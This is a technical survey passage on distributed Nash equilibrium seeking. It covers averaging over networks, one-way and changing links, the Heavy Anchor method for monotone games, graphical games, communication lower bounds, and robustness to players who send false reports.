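A star, in which one hub links to everyone else, also has few links and short paths. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) ranks it with complete graphs and expanders in the fastest group, but a star cannot be that fast if the weights preserve the mean. A hub with 99 neighbours has to divide a total weight of at most 1 among them, so a typical neighbour influences it by about 1%. With a weight of 1/100 on each link, σ is 0.99 and averaging takes about 690 rounds.

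Players in a game must also adjust their actions, so fast averaging is only part of the task. Suppose all players are linked, give each other equal weight and take a plain gradient step after averaging. Only one of the N copies of each action receives its owner's step, so the average of the lists moves exactly as in gradient play with step α/N. For the three firms, α = 1.2 gives an effective step of 0.4. Near the equilibrium, the error then shrinks by 40% per round, just as under full observation, and falls to a thousandth of its initial size in 14 rounds.

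On the line, the same method does best with a step of about 1. The error then shrinks by 7% per round, so it takes about 96 rounds to fall to a thousandth of its starting value. The missing link between firms 1 and 3 makes the search about seven times as long.

With very small steps, the network matters less because the step size limits how fast the players converge. At α = 0.1, the error shrinks by about 2.5% per round on the line and 3.3% when all three firms are linked.

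The rate exp(−k/(γ²N²)) for the Accelerated Direct Method omits a constant that depends on the network. When the network limits the step size, the theorem sets it proportional to 1 − σ², which multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by 1/(1 − σ²). On a line, this factor grows like N², so the guaranteed number of rounds grows like N⁴ if γ stays the same.

### One-way links

Wireless devices may transmit at different power levels, so one can receive another's signal without being able to reach it. Suppose firm 3's transmitter can reach firm 1 directly, but firm 1's signal still reaches only firm 2. If each firm gives equal weight to its own list and every list it receives, the mixing matrix has the rows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

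The rows add up to 1, but the columns do not, so averaging no longer preserves the mean. If the firms hold the numbers 5, 0 and 0, they hold 5/3, 5/3 and 0 after one round, and the mean drops from 5/3 to 10/9. Eventually all three hold 1. In general they settle at 0.2z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.4z₃, so firm 1's number counts half as much as each of the others, because fewer firms hear it.

The vector q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is the left Perron eigenvector of W, meaning that qᵀW = qᵀ and its entries are positive and add up to 1. Such a vector exists for every strongly connected network, meaning one in which messages can travel from any player to any other along the one-way links.

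The method that tracks only average output has a serious problem when the mean is not preserved, because each firm's estimate would approach 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃. This equals the average only when all outputs are equal or by coincidence. With full lists, the equilibrium is still a resting point, but player i's step moves the shared weighted average in proportion to qᵢ, so firm 1 in effect adjusts at half the speed of the other two.

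Bianchi and Grammatico (2020), in *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks*, correct this by dividing each player's slope by qᵢ:

xᵢ(new) = v̂ᵢᵢ − (α/qᵢ) · (player i's slope at v̂ᵢ).

Firm 1 divides its slope by 0.2 and the other two divide theirs by 0.4, which makes the effective speeds equal. The division also resolves a mismatch in the proof. Averaging reliably shrinks disagreement when errors are weighted by q, but strong monotonicity applies when all players' errors have equal weight. After the division, both properties hold in the same measure of distance, and Bianchi and Grammatico prove geometric convergence for small enough steps.

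A player only needs to know how many lists it receives to choose the weights in W. It would also need to know who receives its messages if the columns had to add up to 1. But it does need qᵢ, which depends on the whole network. A safe α depends on how fast the network averages and on the constants of the game.

Players can compute q while they search. Each keeps a second list, which starts with 1 in its own entry and 0 elsewhere, and averages it with the second lists it receives. The three firms' own entries are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2 after one round. After two, they are about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.42, close to the q values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

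Finding a safe fixed step is harder because it still requires information about the network and the game. Without that information, players can use shrinking steps, as in the gossip method. Bianchi and Grammatico prove that any non-increasing sequence of steps works if it tends to zero and has an infinite sum, but they don't prove a geometric rate for this version.

### Links that change over time

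Links can also fail or change as players move. Suppose firm 2 talks to firm 1 in odd rounds and to firm 3 in even rounds. The network is not connected in any single round, but over two rounds the links form the whole line, so information can still reach every firm.

*Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2025) states the condition for one-way links. If the rounds are divided into blocks of a fixed length D, the links that appear during each block must together form a strongly connected network. A network that is connected overall would fail this condition if its periods without communication kept getting longer.

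For plain averaging, Nedić and colleagues show that under this condition the players approach agreement at a geometric rate if each player always gives some weight to its own number and no nonzero weight falls below a fixed positive level. The players agree on the exact mean if the columns of each mixing matrix also add up to 1. Otherwise they may agree on another number, as can happen with one-way links.

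Methods for games that use fixed steps often require more of the network. Bianchi and Grammatico prove geometric convergence on changing networks only if, in every round, the network is strongly connected and σ stays below some fixed number less than 1. Their averaging-first method also needs every row and column of each mixing matrix to sum to 1. A second method allows one-way links if the total weight each player gives equals the total weight it receives. The alternating line does not meet these requirements, and Bianchi and Grammatico leave open the case of networks connected only over several rounds.

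Tatarenko and Nedić mention a more recent proof of geometric convergence for networks with one-way links that change over time. The proof measures the error with weights that depend on the sequence of networks, so it doesn't give an explicit rate for the actions themselves.

### Proved bounds and observed speed

All the rates above are upper bounds on the error. They hold for every game and network that meets the conditions, so they have to cover the worst case, and some steps in the proofs make the bounds looser still.

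In simulations, these methods can work with steps much larger than the proofs allow. Bianchi and Grammatico tested their method for one-way links on 20 firms in seven markets. The theorem allowed a step of about 0.00003, but the firms still converged, and much faster, with a step 400 times larger. When they tested their method for changing one-way networks, a step 1,000 times the proved limit still worked.

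This slack also distorts comparisons that run each method with the largest step its proof allows, as it did in the tests of the proximal method. In another test, Bianchi and Grammatico used a step of 0.002 for their averaging-first method and 0.000004 for the 2019 method of Tatarenko and Nedić. Their method was far faster, mainly because its step was 500 times larger. The 2019 method also converged with the larger step. For the three firms, the averaging-first method is guaranteed to take at most 2,250 rounds with a step just under 0.02, but it takes only about 96 rounds with a step of 1.

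To know whether a bound on the number of rounds can be improved, we need a lower bound, which is a proof that there is a game on which every method of a given kind takes at least a certain number of rounds.

Distance in the network sets a lower limit on the number of rounds. On a line of 100 players, the two end players cannot learn anything about each other in fewer than 99 rounds. For averaging alone, players can come close to this limit. Nedić and colleagues describe an accelerated version in which each player extrapolates its own number, and the number of rounds grows only linearly with the number of players, N, if the players know N roughly.

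Kovalev, Sadiev and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Decentralized Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for a related problem. The number of communication rounds grows like √χ·γ on a fixed network and like χ·γ on a changing one, where χ is large for poorly connected networks. With the Laplacian, χ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest positive one, which gives 3 for the line of three firms and 1 for the triangle. Because the bounds match, no algorithm for that problem can avoid the extra communication rounds that changing links require.

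These bounds do not apply to games under partial-decision information. In the problem of Kovalev and colleagues, workers jointly solve one variational inequality, and each worker's part of it is strongly monotone in the whole vector of decisions. The players' slopes in a game lack this property, so the algorithms have no guarantee for games, and the worst-case examples need not be games of this kind. Tatarenko and Nedić leave lower bounds for these games to future work, so it is unknown whether players who hear only from neighbours could match the exp(−k/γ) rate achieved with full observation.

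## Games that lack strong monotonicity

Most of the convergence results so far need a strictly monotone pseudo-gradient, and the geometric rates need a strongly monotone one. A very small game shows what can happen without either. Two players choose real numbers x₁ and x₂, and their costs are

J₁ = x₁x₂ and J₂ = −x₁x₂.

If x₂ is not zero, player 1 can lower its cost without limit, and the same goes for player 2 if x₁ is not zero. The only equilibrium is therefore (0, 0), where neither player can change its own cost.

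The slopes are x₂ for player 1 and −x₁ for player 2, so gradient play follows dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x₁² + x₂², changes at the rate −2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₁ = 0. Even though each player sees the other's action exactly, players who start at (1, 0) pass through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), return to (1, 0) after about 6.3 units of time, and repeat this cycle forever.

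If the players move in rounds, they drift away from the equilibrium. Each step takes them in a straight line off the circle around the equilibrium and multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²), where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per round. Shrinking the steps doesn't help, because no step reduces the distance.

For any two points x and y in this game, ⟨x − y, F(x) − F(y)⟩ = 0, so F is monotone but not strictly monotone. Researchers call such games merely monotone. The two players who chased each other in the earlier example rotated in the same way, but each player's cost also included the term ½xᵢ², which pulled them inwards.

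### Heavy Anchor

In *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes*, Gadjov and Pavel stop the circling with a method they call Heavy Anchor. Each player i keeps a memory rᵢ of its own past actions, and together the players follow

dr/dt = α(x − r)
dx/dt = −F(x) − β(x − r),

where α and β are positive constants. The memory trails behind the action, so xᵢ − rᵢ points in the direction in which player i has recently been moving. The extra term pushes against that movement, as friction would. The name alludes to the heavy-ball method in optimisation, which adds momentum. Heavy Anchor has a similar form, but with the opposite sign.

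To see why this works, take

V = ½‖x − x⋆‖² + (β/2α)‖r − x⋆‖².

Differentiating and cancelling terms gives

dV/dt = −⟨x − x⋆, F(x) − F(x⋆)⟩ − β‖x − r‖².

The first term is never positive because the game is monotone, and the second is negative whenever x and r differ. The players cannot keep moving while x equals r, because r moves only when x differs from it. If x and r are both at rest, F(x) = 0 and the players are at an equilibrium. In the circling game the first term is always zero, so only friction brings the players closer to equilibrium. With α = β = 1/2, their distance from it shrinks roughly like e^(−t/2).

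When players move in rounds of length s and α = β = 1/(2s), Heavy Anchor steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This combination is a forecast of the next gradient, and the same forecast speeds up convergence in games where two players chase each other.

*Passivity-based Gradient-Play Dynamics for Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Li and Pavel, 2024) shows that Heavy Anchor belongs to a family of methods. In terms of passivity, its memory is a component that loses energy whenever it acts on the players, and other components with this property also work. The paper also extends the approach to players who share limits on their actions.

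Friction also helps players who can only measure their own cost. In *An extremum seeking algorithm for monotone Nash equilibrium problems*, Krilašević and Grammatico (2021) let each player vary its action slightly at its own frequency and estimate the slope of its cost from the measured response. When averaged over these small movements, the players' actions follow the Heavy Anchor equations. They end up near the equilibria, and the designer can bring them as close as desired by making the movements small and slow enough. In a simulation, the standard version without the memory failed to reach the equilibrium.

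### Friction when players rely on estimates

On a network, each player i keeps a full list vᵢ and a memory rᵢ of that whole list:

drᵢ/dt = α(vᵢ − rᵢ)
dvᵢ/dt = −(player i's slope at vᵢ)eᵢ − β(vᵢ − rᵢ) − c Σⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ).

The last term is the usual pull towards neighbours' lists, with strength c.

The circling game shows why friction matters more in games without strong monotonicity. If the two players can only exchange messages and have no friction (β = 0), the delay in their estimates turns the circle into an outward spiral. A stronger pull c slows the spiral's growth but cannot stop it. The distance from the center grows like e^(0.10t) when c = 1 and like e^(0.012t) when c = 10.

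With friction, α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and c = 1, the distance shrinks like e^(−0.11t). Any positive α and β work under full observation, but under partial observation they can fail. With α = β = 1 and c = 1, for example, the players still spiral outwards, and raising c to 3 makes them converge.

Gadjov and Pavel prove that any positive constants work on a connected network if the extended pseudo-gradient is monotone. As Bianchi's result shows, however, that assumption rules out every game in which players need to know one another's actions, including this one. A second theorem replaces it with conditions on F alone. It requires F to be Lipschitz continuous and also to satisfy a reverse condition, which they call inverse Lipschitz:

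‖x − y‖ ≤ R‖F(x) − F(y)‖ for all x and y.

Points that are far apart must therefore have clearly different slopes. In the circling game, F multiplies x by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates every vector by 90 degrees without changing its length. The condition therefore holds with R = 1, although F is not strongly monotone. The condition fails for two players who want to match each other and each have cost (x₁ − x₂)². If both raise their numbers by the same amount, neither slope changes, so no R is large enough.

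Every strongly monotone F meets the new condition with R = 1/μ, which gives R = 1 for the three firms. If F were the gradient of a single convex function, the two conditions would be equivalent. The new condition is weaker in games only because the slopes come from different cost functions.

### Games in which play spirals outwards

The second theorem also covers some games that are not monotone at all. F is hypomonotone with constant ν if

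⟨x − y, F(x) − F(y)⟩ ≥ −ν‖x − y‖² for all x and y,

so that the slopes may push players apart, but only to a limited degree.

Suppose three players have the costs J₁ = x₁x₂, J₂ = x₂x₃ and J₃ = x₃x₁. The slopes of these costs in each player's own action are F(x) = (x₂, x₃, x₁), and the only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0). F only reorders the entries of x, so R = 1. Changing x by d = (1, −1, 0) changes F by (−1, 0, 1), and the inner product of the two changes is −1, which is −½‖d‖². No other change gives a lower ratio of inner product to ‖d‖², so ν = 1/2. If the players see one another's actions and use plain gradient play, their actions spiral outwards like e^(t/2) from almost any starting point.

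Under full observation, Heavy Anchor converges in hypomonotone games if

ν < β < 1/(νR²)

and α is small enough. For these three players, β must be between 1/2 and 2. With β = 1 and α = 0.2, the distance shrinks like e^(−0.06t). Too little friction cannot overcome the outward push, while too much ties the players to their memories, which then drift outwards with them.

The permitted range is empty when νR is 1 or more, as it is when two players both have the cost x₁x₂. From (1, −1), they move straight away from the equilibrium at (0, 0), and friction only slows them down. Heavy Anchor can bring in players who spiral outwards. Their direction keeps turning, so the memory lags to one side and pulls them inwards, whereas it follows directly behind players who move in a straight line.

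When players rely on estimates of the others' actions, both ends of the range for β shrink by a factor of N, the number of players. The pull c must also exceed a threshold that depends on the game and on λ₂. In simulations of quadratic games with ten players on a ring, the theory required a c of about 1,500 in the easiest case and 2.2 million in the hardest. The players converged with these values, but a pull this strong would require very frequent messages. Gadjov and Pavel call the conditions for general games conservative.

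### A rate for merely monotone games

Heavy Anchor runs in continuous time, and its theorem for general games gives no convergence rate. Tatarenko and Nedić prove a rate for their Accelerated Direct Method, in which players move in rounds. They assume that the action sets are bounded and that F is monotone and Lipschitz continuous, but they don't need the inverse Lipschitz condition. The step sizes shrink slightly faster than 1/√k, where k is the round number.

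In merely monotone games the distance to an equilibrium can fall arbitrarily slowly, so they measure progress with a gap function:

g(y) = max ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ over all permitted x.

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y is a Nash equilibrium. Their result concerns a weighted average of all the actions the players have taken so far, though the players' actions may still be changing. Averaging helps in the circling game because the average position over a full circle is its centre.

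For this average, the gap after k rounds is at most a constant times 1/k^(1/2−ε), for any small positive ε. A smaller ε gives a better exponent but a larger constant. When players see every action, the best methods achieve 1/k. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds with full observation, but a little over a hundred times as many when players hear only from neighbours. Tatarenko and Nedić describe the 1/k^(1/2−ε) bound as the first convergence rate for merely monotone games with neighbour-only communication.

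A small gap limits how much any player could gain by deviating. If the gap at y is below δ, for some δ less than 1, then no player can lower its cost by more than

(1 + LD)√δ,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the slopes and D is the largest squared distance between two permitted action vectors. To derive this, one tests the gap at a point that lies a fraction √δ of the way from y to some other permitted point. Because of the square root, the guaranteed limit on a player's gain falls only like 1/k^(1/4−ε), so making it ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many rounds.

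This bound can be very loose. Suppose the players in the circling game may only choose numbers from −1 to 1. The gap at (y₁, y₂) is then |y₁| + |y₂|, and no player can gain more than the gap. At (0.1, 0.1), the gap is 0.2. Player 1 could gain 0.11 and player 2 could gain 0.09. The general bound is about 4, although costs in this game only range from −1 to 1.

Even if no player can gain much by changing its action, the actions may not be close to an equilibrium. For example, a player with the cost function x⁴ does best at 0, but moving there from 0.1 would reduce its cost by only 0.0001.

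The paper's simulations are an easy test of the method. They use 20 and 40 players and slopes of the form CᵀCx + b, where C has two equal rows. CᵀC is symmetric, so F is the gradient of a single convex function and has no rotation to make the players circle. The gap shrank as predicted, but the simulations include no games with rotation, where plain gradient play fails.

### Diagonal dominance

Monotonicity and the inverse Lipschitz condition both concern all the slopes together, so no player can check them alone. Nguyen, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Nash equilibrium seeking over digraphs with row-stochastic matrices and network-independent step-sizes*, use a condition that each player can check from its own cost function. Let μᵢ be the least rate at which player i's slope rises with its own action, and let ℓᵢⱼ be the greatest rate at which it changes with player j's action. The condition,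 called diagonal dominance, is

μᵢ ≥ Σ ℓᵢⱼ, summed over all other players j,

with μᵢ > 0. In other words, each player's own action affects its slope at least as much as all the others' actions combined.

Firm 1's slope is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12, so the three firms just meet the dominance condition, because the coefficient on the firm's own action, 2, equals the sum of the other two, 1 + 1. With a fourth firm the condition would fail, although F would still be strongly monotone. Dominance can also hold when monotonicity fails. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two players with slopes x₁ − 0.9x₂ and −9x₁ + 10x₂. Dominance holds because 1 exceeds 0.9 and 10 exceeds 9. But when the actions change by (2, 1), the slopes change by (1.1, −8). The inner product of these two changes is −5.8, so F is not monotone.

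Strong monotonicity fails here only because of the units of player 2's cost. Dividing that cost by 10 does not change the equilibrium, and the slopes become x₁ − 0.9x₂ and −0.9x₁ + x₂, which are strongly monotone.

Players average and take a gradient step as before, but then move only part of the way from their old lists to the result. The step size can be anything below 1/ℓᵢᵢ, where ℓᵢᵢ is the greatest rate at which the player's slope changes with its own action. For the three firms, this limit is 1/2, whereas the theorem for the earlier averaging-first method allowed steps of just under 0.02 on the line. The new limit does not depend on the network, and the method also works with one-way links, without the correction for players whom few others hear.

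The proof can allow such large steps because it tracks the largest single error in any list, E, instead of the sum of squared errors. Averaging cannot increase E. If firm 1 then takes a step of 0.4, it keeps 0.2 of the error in its own output and adds at most 0.4 of the error in each of the other two entries, so the new error is at most (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4)E = E. Moving only part of the way then rules out endless cycling, and the players converge to an equilibrium, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

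Diagonal dominance is common in engineering problems such as power control in optical networks, where a channel's own power matters more than interference from other channels. The circling game lacks it because each player's slope depends only on the other player's action.

### Finite choices on a graph

Players who choose from a finite list of actions cannot follow a payoff gradient, but they can still switch to a best response. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. Each player sees what its neighbours do, so no player has to estimate the actions that affect its payoff. An equilibrium may still take a long time to reach, because each neighbour's choice depends on its own neighbours' choices, and so on across the network.

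In *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021) study this delay with tools from distributed computing. They treat each player's action as a label on the graph. A labeling is an equilibrium exactly when every player's label is a best response to its neighbours' labels. Players can therefore check an equilibrium after one exchange of messages, even if finding one takes much longer. Computer scientists call such labelings locally verifiable, and for many problems of this kind they have proved limits on how fast a network of computers can find a labeling.

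In the standard model, a computer at each point of the graph exchanges messages with its neighbours once per round. Messages can be any length, and the computers have unlimited computing power. The only limit is distance, because after T rounds a computer has received no information from parts of the network more than T links away.

If best responses always settled within T rounds, the computers could find an equilibrium by imitating the players. They would first assign turns so that no two neighbours move at once, then play out the T rounds. If each player has a bounded number of neighbours, assigning turns takes about log* n rounds, where n is the number of players and log* n is roughly the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. For the number of atoms in the observable universe, it is 5. The whole procedure would take about T + log* n rounds. If no algorithm can find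 an equilibrium that fast, best responses cannot always settle within T rounds. The same argument applies to other rules that use only local information.

The length of the delay depends on the game. In the public-goods game, each player decides whether to produce something that its neighbours can also use, and producing is worthwhile only if no neighbour does. On the line 1–2–3, for example, in equilibrium either player 2 produces alone or players 1 and 3 both produce. If every player moves once per round, one at a time and in any order, the game settles within two rounds, whatever the size of the network. After the first round no two neighbours both produce, because whichever moved later would have chosen not to. In the second round, players with no producing neighbour start to produce, and nobody stops.

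In the minority game, each player chooses −1 or +1 and wants to differ from as many neighbours as possible. An equilibrium always exists, because each switch by a dissatisfied player increases the number of links whose ends differ, and that number cannot grow for ever. But even if everyone has three neighbours, the number of rounds needed to reach an equilibrium grows at least in proportion to log n when all n players start with the same choice, and at least in proportion to log log n when they start with random choices.

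These two games fall on either side of a known gap in the number of rounds a deterministic algorithm needs. When the number of neighbours is bounded, every problem of this kind takes either at most about log* n rounds or at least about log n. On lines and rings the gap is wider, and the number of rounds is either about log* n or proportional to n.

The lower bound for the minority game left open how quickly players could reach an equilibrium. In *Distributed Algorithms for Potential Problems*, Balliu, Boudier and colleagues (2025) gave the first algorithm that is much faster than collecting the whole network's data in one place. When the number of neighbours is bounded, the number of rounds grows like a power of log n. When players can have up to Δ neighbours, a randomised version takes on the order of Δ²(log n)⁶ rounds, and some dependence on Δ is unavoidable.

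Simple best responses can be far slower. Balliu and colleagues show a network in which one dissatisfied player's switch makes the next player dissatisfied, and so on through the whole network, which takes a number of rounds proportional to n. Such chains arise when most players are only just satisfied. The algorithm prevents them by switching whole groups of players at once when this greatly increases the number of links between players with different actions. Some players are worse off for a while, but most members of the group end up so firmly satisfied that they stay satisfied when players nearby switch later.

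Players can earn good payoffs before play converges, even when convergence is slow. Hirvonen and colleagues construct minority games in which everyone has d neighbours and the best outcome gives 2(d + 1) times the total payoff of the worst equilibrium, or 202 times for d = 100. However, no local algorithm can find such a good outcome if its number of rounds grows more slowly than log n. Such an algorithm can achieve at most about 21 times the total payoff that best responses achieve on average from a random start.

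Some graphical games have no equilibrium unless players randomise, and it can be hard to tell which ones. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) considers graphical games in which players have many actions compared with their number of neighbours. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is easy if each player has at most 27 actions. With 28 or more it is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for every such game unless P = NP.

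### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Other lower bounds apply to the number of bits that players must exchange. Suppose two players each have N actions, may randomise, and know only their own payoff table. They want to find an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than a small fixed amount by deviating. Some approximate equilibrium can be described in a number of bits proportional to (log N)². But Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, prove that finding one can require exchanging close to N² bits, nearly as many as sending an entire payoff table.

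The same bound limits how fast players can learn to play an equilibrium. In uncoupled dynamics, each player's behaviour depends only on its own payoffs and on the actions it has seen others take. The number of rounds such players need equals the number of bits they must exchange, up to a logarithmic factor. These players see every action, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing each other's payoffs, and it remains if they see only some of the actions.

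In games where each player has two actions, the communication needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if a small fraction of them may play badly. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites this result by Babichenko and Rubinstein.

The three firms also know only their own costs, but they converge quickly because their game is strongly monotone. The lower bounds hold for the hardest games, which strong monotonicity excludes. Players in general games can instead settle for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. For two players with N actions each, Göös and Rubinstein note that an approximate correlated equilibrium takes only about N log N bits to find.

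## When players can gain by sending false reports

Methods in which players exchange estimates assume that players report honestly, even though they choose their actions selfishly. In the method of Salehisadaghiani and colleagues, for example, each player minimises only its own cost but still sends its neighbours its true action. A firm that would change its output to earn more might also misreport that output for the same reason.

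### What a lie is worth

Suppose the three firms cannot see one another's outputs, and firm 1 claims to make 6. If firms 2 and 3 believe it, their best response is to make 2 each. Firm 1 then does best to make 4, rather than the 6 it claimed. The price is 4, and firm 1 earns 16 instead of 9. If it claims 12 and its rivals believe it, they produce nothing, and firm 1 makes 6 and earns the monopoly profit of 36.

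If firm 1 claims an output of c, each rival makes (12 − c)/3. Firm 1 then makes 2 + c/3 and earns (2 + c/3)², so the more it claims, the more it earns. If it claims 6, for example, it earns 16 by making only 4, but would earn 12 if it made 6 as claimed.

On the line 1–2–3, firm 2 sees firm 1's output, so firm 1 cannot fool it. But each end firm learns about the other only from firm 2. If firm 2 tells each end firm that the other makes 4, they make 2 each, and firm 2 makes 4 and earns 16. If it tells each that the other makes 6, firm 2 can make 6, and the end firms stop producing.

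A firm can manipulate the method of Koshal and colleagues, which tracks only average output, with one false number, because the method never corrects a wrong starting value. If firm 1 adds 2 to its first number, its rivals will always overestimate total output by 2. Firm 1 can correct for this in its own calculations, and the outputs settle at (4, 2, 2), as they did when firm 1 claimed 6.

If all three firms lie but believe one another, the result depends on how much they overstate their output. When they all claim 4, each makes 2 and earns 12, as in a cartel. When they all claim 6, each expects its rivals to make 12 together, so none of them produces anything.

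Firms can detect a lie from the market price. When firm 1 claimed 6, its rivals expected a price of 2, but the price was 4. Firm 2 can work out that the other two made 6 units in total instead of 8, but it cannot tell whether firm 1 made 4 instead of 6 or firm 3 made nothing instead of 2. Firm 2 may not complain, because it earned 8 when it expected 4, although it would have earned 9 if everyone had been honest.

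### Reasons to expect honesty

It is reasonable to assume that players report honestly when they have a common goal, when a central authority guides them, or when the system makes false messages impossible (Gadjov and Pavel, 2021, *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*). For instance, a company that owns a fleet of drones can program all of them to report their true positions.

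This defence fails when players control their own software. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) studies agents who run the algorithm themselves and choose what to send. They can no longer trust anything a neighbour relays about the rest of the network. The paper identifies a class of algorithms that cannot make honesty worthwhile under these conditions. It also constructs one that makes honesty worthwhile when the problem is to choose a valuable set of agents, no two of whom are neighbours. That algorithm is slower than the version for reliable communication, needs randomness, and makes honesty the best choice only if the other agents also follow the rules.

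Another defence is that players need one another's information. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment*, argue that once the others play their equilibrium strategies, a player must play its own to avoid a higher cost, and that this encourages communication. But this gives players a reason only to listen, not to report truthfully. Firm 1 wants accurate reports from its rivals and still gains by sending them a false one. The argument also assumes that the others are already at the equilibrium, but firm 1's false report moves them away from it.

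Penalties can deter false reports if someone can check them. Firm 1 gains 27 by claiming 12, so an inspector who checks one report in ten would have to charge a fine of at least 270 to deter that claim. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (2021) derives such thresholds for players whose reports can be checked only in part, and finds that the necessary penalty falls as the game gets longer. Firms on a network without a central authority have nobody to inspect reports or collect fines.

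A small penalty for lying is not enough to prevent false reports. Suppose firm 1 loses the square of the gap between its claim and its output. If it claims 6 while making 4, it loses 4 and is left with 12, which is still more than 9. *Who Says What* (2026) reaches a similar result for players who want to coordinate with their neighbours. A player misreports to a naive neighbour if a slight distortion increases its payoff from coordination by more than the penalty reduces it.

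### Truthful and adversarial players

Gadjov and Pavel define honesty through the problem that each player solves. A truthful player minimises its cost over its own action, subject to two constraints:

1. Its estimate vector equals the messages it receives.
2. The messages it sends equal its estimate vector.

An adversarial player drops the second constraint and relaxes the first. Its list must still match what its neighbours say about the other players' actions, but it need not match what they say about its own, because then the player would have to play the false action it reports. In the example, firm 1's list is (4, 2, 2), but it sends (6, 2, 2).

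A player also counts as adversarial under this definition if its messages differ from its list for any other reason, such as a broken transmitter, a jammed signal or an outsider who alters messages in transit. A method that can handle adversarial players can therefore also handle these faults.

Players cannot detect a lie from messages alone. In distributed optimisation, an adversarial agent behaves exactly like a truthful agent with a different, equally valid cost function. The same problem arises among the three firms. If firm 1 received a subsidy of 4 per unit, it would make 6 when its rivals made 2 each, and it would truthfully report 6. Firms 2 and 3 don't know firm 1's costs, so they cannot tell from its messages whether it is subsidised or lying.

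A player in a game can also compare the cost it actually incurs with the cost it computed from its list. If the two differ, some message must have been false. As firm 2 found, the player usually can't tell who lied unless there is only one other player.

Gadjov and Pavel therefore let each player see some of the others' actions directly. A drone, for example, might measure the positions of nearby drones and hear about distant ones by radio. Its measurements are always correct, but the radio messages may be wrong.

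A player may be unable to learn another's action even from players who observe it directly. Suppose player 1 sees players 2 and 3, who both see player 4. If player 2 says that player 4's action is 3 and player 3 says that it is 5, player 1 cannot tell who is lying. A third witness would let player 1 identify the true action, provided that at most one of the three lies.

### Filtering out false reports

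Gadjov and Pavel's algorithm builds on this idea of extra witnesses. Let D be the largest number of adversarial players that any truthful player has among its neighbours. Players must know D in advance, though not who the liars are. In each round, a truthful player does the following:

1. It exchanges lists with its neighbours.
2. For every action that it can see, it enters the true value.
3. For every other action, it compares the values it received with its own estimate. It discards the D highest of those above its estimate and the D lowest of those below it. If one side has fewer than D values, it discards all of them. It then takes a weighted average of its own estimate and the values that remain.
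4. It takes a gradient step at the new list, with a fixed step size.

Suppose D is 1 and a player estimates some distant action at 3. Its neighbours report 2.8, 3.1, 3.4 and 9. The player discards the lowest and highest reports, 2.8 and 9, and averages the other two with its own estimate, which gives about 3.17 with equal weights.

A careful liar could send 3.3 instead of 9, and the player would keep that value. This does no harm, because a false value that passes the filter is always between two honest ones. If it is above the player's own estimate, the player has discarded D values at least as high. At least one of those is honest, because there are at most D liars and one of them sent the value the player kept. The false value is therefore between the player's own estimate and another honest value, so averaging it in has the same effect as giving different weights to the honest values.

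The algorithm needs two conditions on the network. The first is that each truthful player receives messages from at least 2D + 1 neighbours, so that honest neighbours outnumber liars. Gadjov and Pavel show why a second is needed with an example in which everyone has enough neighbours, but information about player 7 can reach players 1, 2 and 3 only through player 4, who is adversarial and can change it.

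The other condition ensures that news of every action can spread despite the filter. It starts with a group made up of any player m and everyone who sees m's action directly. At least one player outside this group must receive messages from 2D + 1 or more of its members, and the same must hold for any larger group that still leaves someone out. The filter removes at most 2D of these messages, so at least one remains. The outsider can then join the group, and repeating the argument eventually brings in every player. Gadjov and Pavel call a network with this property (2D + 1)-information robust.

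The method requires a lot of direct observation. The starting group must have at least 2D + 1 members, so at least 2D other players must see each action. Even with only one liar in each neighbourhood, two other players must see each action. The three firms cannot use the method, because no firm has the three neighbours it would need, and if two rivals saw each firm's output, every firm would already see everything. Four firms that all exchange messages could use it if at least two rivals saw each firm's output.

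### What the theorem covers

Gadjov and Pavel prove that every player's list converges to the Nash equilibrium if both conditions hold, F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz continuous, players may choose any real number, and the step size is small enough. This is the equilibrium of the full game, including the liars' own actions. Comparable filters in distributed optimisation lead agents only to some compromise between their separate optima. The result for games is stronger because players who see an action directly feed its true value into the network.

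The proof also assumes that adversarial players, though free to send any messages they like, base their own estimates on honest messages and adjust their actions by the same downhill steps as everyone else. Gadjov and Pavel justify the first assumption by noting that a liar has its own cost to minimise and will want to protect itself from other liars, for instance by using the same filter.

The second requirement excludes players who manipulate others through their actions. Firm 1, for example, could gain by holding its output at 6 while its rivals adjusted. No filter would prevent this, because the rivals would be responding to a true report.

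Gadjov and Pavel simulated 96 mobile robots, 12 of them adversarial. Each robot's goal was to keep its set position relative to certain others and to keep the group's average position near a target. The robots could observe and receive messages from others up to two grid units away in the planned formation. The adversarial robots added random noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to every list they sent. With a step size of 1/40, the robots still approached the equilibrium.

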